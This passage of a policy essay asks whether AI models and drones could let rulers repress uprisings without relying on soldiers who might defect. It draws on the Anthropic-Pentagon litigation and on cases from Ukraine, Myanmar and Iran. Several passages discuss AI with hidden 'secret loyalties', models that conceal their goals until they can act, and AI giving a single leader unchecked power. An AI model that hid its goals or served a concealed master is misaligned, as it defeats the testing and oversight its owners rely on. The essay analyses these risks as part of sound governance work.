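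The Pentagon objected to a private company limiting lawful military operations. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over his department. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could alter or disable its model during an operation. His doubts grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identify that operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted against Anthropic, that the company did not object to that use.

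In August the California court ruled for Anthropic on one of the designations. It found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond and acted arbitrarily. It also found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The court stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but held that it could not lawfully punish Anthropic so broadly.

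The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. The law in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The majority held that under this broader law, the question "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Even without a remote switch, Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and its restrictions had already stopped the model from doing some tasks government users requested. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as aimed at deliberate subversion and thought it did not cover a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product.

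On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The designation stands until a court overturns the September ruling.

### What a supplier's refusal could achieve

An elected government can fairly argue that private companies should not decide how its armed forces operate, since a supplier powerful enough to stop a dictator's massacre might also be able to stop a legitimate military operation. Whichever side one takes, the case shows how much leverage a supplier had in practice.

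Anthropic had little control over a model it had already delivered. It could not see the Pentagon's instructions to Claude, and its ban on the two uses existed only in the contract. A government prepared to break the contract could have kept using the model, except for tasks that Claude's training led it to refuse. SpaceX has much more leverage in Ukraine, because some Ukrainian drones need a live connection to its satellites.

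Supplier refusal was also slow to take effect. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, ten times as long as Egypt's 2011 uprising lasted. A dictator who lost his AI supplier on the first day of mass protests could probably keep using its software until the protests ended.

Alternative suppliers weaken refusal further. Hours after the Pentagon announced its break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal. In a leaked internal memo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater", though he was judging a competitor. If a ruler had five equally good suppliers, and each independently had a 50 percent chance of refusing him, all five would refuse only about 3 percent of the time. Refusal works much better when one firm is far ahead of the others or when they all follow the same rule.

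Punishing one firm may also make the others more compliant, because it raises D, the penalty for defecting in the earlier algebra, for every firm that is watching. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk becoming a national security threat itself. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic made a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, saying that American companies would risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon.

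Anthropic kept some bargaining power because the government still wanted its products, and a supplier is harder to punish when its competitors can't match what it offers. A day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, officials were discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, a newer model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it.

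A company in a dictatorship would have far less protection than Anthropic, which could publish its reasons for refusing, sue the government and win in at least one court. A dictator could arrest the directors or take over the firm. The company's refusal might therefore be most useful before it had delivered the software or opened an office in the country.

### Machines built to refuse

Developers can train a machine to refuse certain orders, even though it has no conscience. If the training works, restraint would depend on decisions the developers made months or years earlier rather than on whoever is in the control room.

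Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that developers will do the opposite. Leaders must earn the allegiance of human staff and can lose it. But if AI systems can do the same work and have what they call "singular loyalty", putting one person's orders first, the leader no longer has to persuade anyone. He could even replace the supporters who helped him take power. Forethought thinks this could happen through fairly ordinary decisions. In one of its scenarios, an AI company lets a system follow any legal instruction because its managers think further ethical limits would hurt productivity. In another, a popular president demands that AI systems throughout the government put his directives first, and the courts allow it.

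One proposed remedy is for AI agents to refuse a commander's illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design agents to refuse to break a core set of laws, including criminal and constitutional law, even when the people they work for tell them to. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman", which would commit crimes for its employer without the fear of prison that might deter a human accomplice.

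Law-following drones would help most where a ruler has to break the law to stay in power. If the constitution protects peaceful assembly and the president orders a massacre, the drone should stay on the ground. But many rulers can change the law first, by declaring an emergency or banning all gatherings. The drone would then need some way to decide whether the decree was valid. The judges in Washington took four months after hearing Anthropic's case to decide what one statute meant, and they still disagreed. A drone over a crowd might have seconds to decide, and a ruler who controlled the courts could have them approve his orders.

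Some developers have published rules for their models that go beyond obeying the law. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a document it calls a constitution. The version released in January 2026 makes nearly the same argument as the literature on defection, that people who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate. It asks Claude to refuse to be one of those "many hands", as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people are gaining it through a fair process, acting openly, and remaining subject to checks such as courts and elections. At the start of 2026, OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, listed persecution and mass surveillance among the harms that its models should never facilitate.

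Rules for public models may not cover the versions that security forces use. Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-access models and allows for specialised ones that do not fully fit it. Since 2025 the company has supplied national security users with a separate version of Claude, called Claude Gov. The ordinary commercial model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. The correction was sensible for a public health agency, but it also shows that a developer can adjust refusals to suit the customer.

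Whoever controls a model's training can leave out such refusals. A ruler who can't buy an obedient system might train his own or adapt an open-weight model. Developers' rules would therefore restrain him only while systems with those rules were clearly better than systems without them, or while he lacked the engineers to make his own.

If the software still refused some orders, its refusal could be unusually powerful. When a fifth of 10,000 soldiers refuse, the ruler still has 8,000. But copies of the same model tend to make similar choices in similar situations, so if one drone in a fleet of 600 refuses to attack a peaceful crowd, the rest may refuse too, without the delay in a mutiny while soldiers wait to see what others do. Spare drones would not help the ruler if they ran the same software. He would have to replace the model, give the controls to human operators or feed the software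 false information about the crowd. A false report that the crowd is armed might work on software much as it does on soldiers, and software that relies only on its cameras and databases may have no way to check it.

### Whether a ruler could trust the machines

AI agents may also be unreliable enforcers. *Algorithmic A-Legality* argues that authoritarian states control people largely through threats, which don't work on AI agents. An agent may break the law or undermine the regime, but the state can't imprison it or frighten it into confessing.

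A ruler has ways to control software other than punishment, however. He can test, retrain or replace a system far more easily than he can a general. Punishment is mainly a way of making people do what they would otherwise avoid, and he wouldn't need it if the machine reliably did as he asked. The argument is stronger where he can't tell whether the machine will do so.

At a US appeals court hearing in May 2026, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The California court noted that language models can depart from their developers' goals, and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision. A dictator buying similar systems for enforcement would face the same uncertainty, though neither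 court was considering that situation.

Protesters would not necessarily be safer if the drones were unreliable. If one drone in twenty fails at random, the ruler can send more, and some of the faults may cause drones to kill people he meant to spare. A software fault shared by every drone is more dangerous to him because it could disable the whole force at once. He would have particular reason to worry about a fault that appeared only during a real uprising. He could test each new version of the software before using it, as the Pentagon and its cloud providers do with Claude, but a staged protest may differ from a real one in ways that affect how the software behaves.

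Machines might also be reliably loyal to someone other than the ruler. Forethought describes "secret loyalties", in which an AI system appears to serve its owner while advancing another person's interests. It considers company executives the most likely source, because an executive could have AI systems build the same hidden loyalty into each new generation. Researchers have already demonstrated models that hide their goals until they can act on them, and Forethought thinks that tests before deployment could easily miss such a system. A ruler who replaces generals he suspects with machines might therefore find the machines' loyalty even harder to judge.

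A dictator could reduce the risk by buying from several suppliers and letting no single system control the whole force. Forethought recommends similar measures to democracies to protect against coups, along with a rule that no one person should direct enough military AI to stage one. A dictator would welcome the division of suppliers, but he would want to exempt himself from the limit on one person's control.

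A ruler who still distrusted the software could require a person's involvement before it could fire, or use it only to find protesters and leave the shooting to a guard he knew. Either way, he would still depend on some of the people he had hoped to replace.

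## Partly automated forces

So far, every government that has used machines against its own population has also used people. In such a mixed force, the importance of a predictor such as ties to protesters depends on how many machines the ruler has, how large a force he needs and which jobs the machines can do.

### How many machines it takes

Suppose a ruler has 100 units and needs 60 of them to put down an uprising. Half of the human units refuse if their soldiers have ties to the crowd, and a fifth refuse if they don't. If all 100 units are human, 50 obey when the soldiers have ties and 80 obey when they don't, so ties determine whether he stays in power.

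If he replaces 20 of the units with machines, 80 human units remain. With ties, 40 of them obey. Adding the machines makes exactly 60, so he stays in power. Ties sway each soldier as strongly as before, and half of the soldiers still refuse, but their refusal no longer changes the outcome.

In general, if M of the 100 units are machines and a share r of the human units refuse, the ruler has

M + (1 − r)(100 − M)

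units that carry out his orders.

| Machines | Working units, with ties | Working units, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 80 |
| 20 | 60 | 84 |
| 50 | 75 | 90 |
| 80 | 90 | 96 |

A ruler who needs 90 units, perhaps because the protests have spread to every city, needs 80 machines if his soldiers have ties to the crowd and 50 if they don't. With 40 machines he falls in either case, but with 60 he falls only if his soldiers have ties. Automation can therefore strengthen a predictor before weakening it, because ties can't change the outcome for a ruler who would fall even if his soldiers had none.

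The measured effect of ties in a partly automated force would depend on the outcome studied. Ties would predict refusals at every level of automation below 100 percent, but they might not predict whether the ruler survived.

The example is simplified, because "half refuse" is an average. If each of the 80 human units independently had a 50 percent chance of refusing, the ruler with 20 machines would have the 60 units he needs only about 54 percent of the time. He would need 33 machines to be about 96 percent sure. Real units watch each other, as in the threshold model, so refusals would cluster and he would want an even larger margin.

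He would need fewer machines if he knew which units would refuse. Replacing units at random wastes half the machines on soldiers who would have obeyed. If he could identify the 50 units that would refuse, replacing ten of them would be enough to reach 60.

The ruler also depends on the crew that runs the machines. If one crew runs all 20 and refuses, a ruler with ties in his infantry is left with 40 units, ten fewer than if he had never automated. Without those ties, he would still have 64 and survive. So when the crew refuses, ties in the infantry again decide whether he survives. If there is a 30 percent chance that the crew refuses, these ties lower his chance of survival from 100 to 70 percent. They would lower it further if they also made the crew more likely to refuse.

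### Drones over protesters

So far the arithmetic has assumed that a machine can do anything a human unit can. Recent crackdowns suggest otherwise.

In January 2026, Iranian police circulated a video of drones hovering outside apartment windows to find people chanting slogans such as "death to the dictator". According to Gulf News' *Drones, automation and speed*, security forces then put warning stickers on the doors and arrested some of the residents. The police made the video for the public, so it is better evidence of what they wanted people to fear than of how many people the drones caught.

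People carried out most of the rest of the crackdown. The paramilitary Basij mobilised within hours. *Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* (2026), a country bulletin on Iran, cites verified video of security forces using batons and firearms, and estimates of roughly 12,000 to 20,000 deaths by mid-January. It records only one protest between 14 and 28 January. Human Rights Watch (2026) says the forces reportedly arrested tens of thousands of people, and that the authorities tortured detainees and refused to say where they were. The drones may have made the arrests easier to plan, but the outcome depended on thousands of people willing to shoot, arrest and guard.

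Tear gas is easier to deliver by machine. On 28 November 2026, thousands of people in Tirana, Albania, demanded Prime Minister Edi Rama's resignation and clashed with police (ABC News' *Clashes erupt in Albania's capital* (2026)). UNN's *В Албании силовики применили дроны для сбрасывания гранат со слезоточивым газом* (2026) reports that drones probably dropped gas grenades into the crowd and that 61 people were hurt in the protests. By about four in the afternoon, the protesters had withdrawn to Skanderbeg Square, while a police water cannon was still spraying (24 Orë's *Dronët me gaz lotsjellës* (2026)). A photograph of one downed drone's electronics showed a brand name that Gazeta Shqip's *Teknologji izraelite për hedhjen e gazit lotsjellës ndaj protestuesve* links to an Israeli maker of gas-dispersal systems.

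A drone that drops gas keeps police out of the crowd's reach, which makes fraternisation harder. Few of the officers it replaces would probably have refused to use gas, because police who object to shooting will often use gas instead. The drone also can't stay behind to keep a square empty after the crowd has left.

AI surveillance is much more widespread. *From Democracies to Autocracies* compares six systems, including the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in China, Sfera in Russia and Lavender in Israel. All six find, track or flag people and leave the next step to somebody else. The comparison also found that human oversight often failed because operators did not follow the rules for checking the systems. *From Democracies to Autocracies* treats this as a problem of accountability, but it also matters for defection, because an officer who approves whatever the software flags no longer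 uses his chance to refuse, even though he still formally makes the decision.

### Holding ground and taking prisoners

The best evidence that machines can hold ground comes from the war in Ukraine. A remote-controlled vehicle with a machine gun defended a road junction against Russian attacks for 45 days in the summer of 2025, with its operator about 10 km away (Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026)). No infantry held the position with it. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Ground Drone With Machine Gun Defends Frontline Position Solo* reports that the unit sent the vehicle to the sector daily, so someone probably recharged or reloaded it during those six weeks.

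Holding a junction at the front is also simpler than holding one in a capital, because the vehicle could fire at any soldier who approached. In a city under curfew, a machine would have to let ambulances and power-station workers through, and without a curfew it would have to let nearly everybody through.

Soldiers have also surrendered to machines. Defense One (2026) quotes a Ukrainian brigade's account of a July 2025 attack on a Russian dugout by aerial drones and ground robots carrying explosives. When another robot approached, the survivors surrendered to avoid being blown up. Drones led them to the Ukrainian lines, where soldiers took them into custody. In January 2026, three Russian soldiers surrendered to an uncrewed ground vehicle near Lyman, which the Lowy Institute thinks was probably the first surrender of its kind.

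A ruler could use the same threat to march protesters to waiting trucks, but only if they were willing to walk. If 5,000 people sat down and linked arms, the machines would have to kill them, gas them or leave them there, whereas police can carry them away. Someone must also guard the prisoners. If a prison needs one guard on duty for every ten inmates, 20,000 detainees would need 2,000 guards on duty, or about 6,000 over three shifts. Electronic locks and cameras could reduce that number, but guards also feed prisoners, move them and deal with the sick.

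Andrii Biletskyi, the Ukrainian corps commander, has argued that ground robots could reduce the need for front-line infantry by up to 30 percent by the end of 2026, and eventually by up to 80 percent. If those figures carried over to the example, 30 machines would be enough for a ruler who needed 60 units, and 80 would be just enough for one who needed 90. But Biletskyi was talking about trench warfare, and his corps is one of the leading users of these robots.

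The result changes a good deal if some tasks require people. Suppose that 45 of the 60 units must arrest people, guard prisoners and occupy buildings, and that machines can't do these tasks. The ruler with ties in his army and 20 machines has 60 working units, but only 40 are human, so he fails. Replacing more soldiers with machines leaves him with even fewer obedient human units. He needs at least 20 machines to reach 60 working units, but he can have at most 10 if he is to keep 45 obedient human units.

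The ruler can avoid this only by adding machines without dismissing any soldiers. If he keeps all 100 human units and buys 10 machines, he has 60 obedient units, 50 of them human. As long as arrests and detention still require people, a ruler with an unreliable army would do better to keep or even enlarge it than to replace it.

### Myanmar's drones and conscripts

Myanmar's junta seized power in February 2021 and crushed months of mass protest, killing more than 500 people while monitoring the crowds with surveillance drones. Many of its opponents then took up arms. By 2025 the military had about 134,000 personnel, down from 400,000 before the coup, according to estimates in Reuters' *Human‑wave attacks and drones* (2025). Other estimates of its original size are lower, but all indicate a large decline. ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) reports low morale, frequent desertion under attack,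 and many captured soldiers who chose not to rejoin the army after their release.

The junta seems to have bought drones partly to make up for these losses. ACLED, an organisation that monitors conflicts, says weak ground forces and a shortage of foreign currency for jet fuel pushed the military to improve its drone programme. Arnold (2026), in *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight*, calls manpower the junta's biggest weakness and says the junta needed to compensate for it. The motive is partly an inference, because neither source had access to the junta's planning. ACLED's report draws on 17 interviews with resistance members, soldiers who had abandoned the military, journalists and analysts.

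The generals also had an obvious military reason to adopt drones, and might well have done so even if none of their soldiers had deserted. In late 2023, an alliance of rebel groups used swarms of cheap drones to overrun fortified bases in the north-east, in an offensive called Operation 1027. The military then copied the rebels, buying 2,000 to 3,000 agricultural drones from China in mid-2024 and refitting them as weapons. In July it set up a drone directorate.

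The junta introduced conscription in February 2024, a few months before it bought those drones. Reuters reports that 70,000 to 80,000 recruits had joined by the end of 2025, and Asia Times puts the total at 90,000 or more. The generals evidently needed infantry even with drones. Arnold describes their aim as surrounding infantry, artillery and aircraft with large numbers of drones.

In October 2025, the military shelled the village of Pazun Myaung and struck it with drones for seven days, then sent in waves of infantry until the rebels withdrew. Two rebel fighters told Reuters that junta troops used to flee quickly when losses mounted, but that now another soldier came forward whenever one died. One of the fighters thought commanders were threatening some of the soldiers at gunpoint. If that is accurate, the junta dealt with desertion partly by frightening its soldiers more.

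The combination brought limited gains. Between June and August 2025, the military retook several strategic towns and reopened important highways, but it did not recover most of the towns or countryside it had lost the year before. Arnold doubts that drones can decisively pacify large rural areas, because rebels driven out of a town can regroup and attack the roads. ACLED thought the military's air superiority was unlikely to change the overall balance on the ground.

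The effect of the drones can't be separated from everything else that changed. China pressed several rebel groups into ceasefires and restricted their supplies. The military replaced inexperienced officers, gave tired units more rest and let lower-level commanders call in air strikes. The rebels also had drones, so a ruler can't assume that only his side will have cheap machines. By mid-2025 ACLED had recorded more than 2,100 drone strikes by resistance groups and about 570 by the military, though jamming and Chinese export controls were by then reducing the rebels' advantage.

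Killing civilians required much less of the army than retaking territory did. ACLED attributes at least 191 deaths to the military's drone strikes, at least 158 of them civilian.

Myanmar's civil war is the nearest thing to a test of whether a ruler can replace deserters with drones. The drones made the remaining soldiers more effective, but desertion still hurt the junta, which had to draft tens of thousands of people to replace the men it had lost. The war is spread over a large country, however, and a crisis in one capital might need far fewer soldiers.

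### Soldiers who expect to be replaced

A ruler who wants to replace his soldiers with machines must get through a period in which they know his plan and are still armed. No study has examined how troops react to machines that will take over their jobs. The closest parallel may be the recruitment of foreigners, which can also make local soldiers feel pushed aside.

The mutiny study by Escribà-Folch, Faulkner and Mehrl was mainly about recruiting foreigners. They counted a country as doing this if its policy brought at least a hundred foreigners into the regular armed forces, and found 43 occasions between 1948 and 2015 when a government began doing so. Starting was associated with a rise of 3.3 to 4.4 percentage points in the chance of a mutiny that year, a rough doubling of the average chance of about 3.4 percent.

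Escribà-Folch and colleagues offer two explanations. Foreigners compete with local soldiers for pay, promotion and jobs, and local soldiers may also resent outsiders in command or think the government no longer values them. In Uganda, Idi Amin began enlisting large numbers of Sudanese and Zaireans after he took power in 1971, and foreigners eventually made up three-quarters of the army. Acholi and Langi soldiers mutinied in 1971 as Amin's forces sidelined and killed them. The killings were a much stronger reason to mutiny than competition for jobs, so the case is consistent with the theory but doesn't isolate the effect of recruiting foreigners.

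The result is also statistically fragile, because with only 43 starts of foreign recruitment it must depend on a small number of mutinies. Escribà-Folch and colleagues acknowledge that a few more cases could change it. They found no link between starting foreign recruitment and coups.

Once in place, foreign recruits seemed to protect the government from some other causes of mutiny. Civil war was associated with a rise in the risk of mutiny of 2.8 percentage points in armies without foreign recruits, but only 0.5 points in armies with them. The pattern was similar for conflicts between states. This could be because governments gave foreigners the most dangerous or hated work. The result for mass protest, which matters most here, is inconclusive. The rise in risk that accompanied protest was the same size with or without foreign recruits, but few countries in the data had both protest and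 foreign recruits.

Mehrl and Escribà-Folch found in earlier work that foreign recruits may instead reduce the number of protests that start. A visible force of machines might affect activists in a similar way. After the 2011 uprising, Bahrain sought up to 2,500 additional riot police, drill instructors and guards from Pakistan to prepare for the next one.

If automation followed the same course, a ruler would be in most danger at the beginning. If he took three years to introduce his machines, and the increase that Escribà-Folch and colleagues found in the first year lasted throughout, the chance of at least one mutiny in that time would rise from about 10 percent to about 20 percent. He could often end a mutiny by paying the mutineers, as the government of Côte d'Ivoire did. A mutiny that coincided with mass protest would be much more dangerous, especially if he had already dismissed some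 of his human units and their replacement machines weren't working yet.

The analogy between machines and foreign troops fails in several places. Unlike machines, foreign troops can join a mutiny, sympathise with one or demand higher pay. Using machines also avoids resentment of foreign officers, unless the supplier insists on sending some. A ruler can also hide the machines' purpose by buying them supposedly for the border and later moving them to the capital, which is harder to do with several thousand foreign soldiers.

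Machines could provoke a stronger reaction than foreign soldiers did because they might replace nearly everybody. Except in extreme cases such as Amin's, local soldiers could expect to keep their jobs alongside the foreigners. A soldier who thinks his whole profession will disappear has less to gain from waiting and, like a general who expects to lose his companies, has reason to act while he still can.

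Soldiers may, however, welcome machines that do work they hate. The Ukrainian brigade that captured the dugout emphasised that it had lost nobody. Infantry who would otherwise have to cross a minefield have good reason to prefer to send a robot, and conscripts who want to go home may not care what replaces them. Career police with steady pay and little danger would have more reason to object. A ruler could reduce the risk by automating dangerous or unpopular jobs first and guaranteeing the pensions of the people he replaced, though they would have to trust him to keep paying after he no longer needed them.

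### Rulers who fell although the army obeyed

A ruler who gets through the transition may still lose power. In the forty uprisings, 12 of the 19 rulers whose armies repressed the uprising were out of power within a year, mostly because of pressure from inside the regime.

A force that always obeys might even increase that pressure, because a leader who can order a massacre without asking anyone alarms his colleagues as well as the protesters. Erich Honecker lost the leadership of East Germany in October 1989 because other leaders of the ruling party feared that his hard line against the protests would bring them all down. His army stayed in its barracks, so the case doesn't count as repression, but their fear would have been at least as reasonable if he had had machines that fired on command.

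Nine of the 40 rulers stayed in power through the year. Seven were among the 19 whose armies repressed, and the armies of the other two, Ramiz Alia of Albania and Didier Ratsiraka of Madagascar, had shifted their loyalty. Alia and Ratsiraka both lost power after later elections. Under the earlier rough calculation, in which machines turned every defection into repression, about 15 rulers would have stayed in power through the year.

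That figure is too high if armies mostly abandoned rulers who were going to fall anyway, and the error could be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that when their armies repress, strong rulers survive half the time and weak rulers a tenth of the time. If 13 of the 19 were strong and 6 were weak, about 7 would survive, which matches the record. If only 4 of the other 21 were strong, forcing their armies to repress would save about 4 of the 21. The total would be 11 survivors, only two more than actually survived.

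The estimate of how many rulers would survive could also be too low, since some of the 19 armies repressed at first and later fractured. Besides the armies of Venezuela and Mali, Croissant and colleagues mention Libya's, which split in 2011. If machines had saved all three rulers, 10 of the 19 would have survived, and at that rate 21 of 40 would survive. Some rulers may also have been weak only because everyone expected their soldiers to desert, a weakness that machines would have removed.

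Repression may also work better than it used to. Before 2000, 3 of the 13 rulers whose armies repressed stayed in power through the year, and since then 4 of 6 have. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in eight, so the improvement may not be real. A year is also a short period to judge by, since Bashar al-Assad counts as one of the four recent survivors but fell in December 2024.

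Iran is another of the four, for suppressing the 2009 protests. Its forces obeyed again in January 2026, and the regime was still in power that December under a new supreme leader. In *Tehran Games*, Azizi (2026) describes Mojtaba Khamenei as consolidating power while hardliners closer to him, such as Mohsen Rezaei, gain influence.
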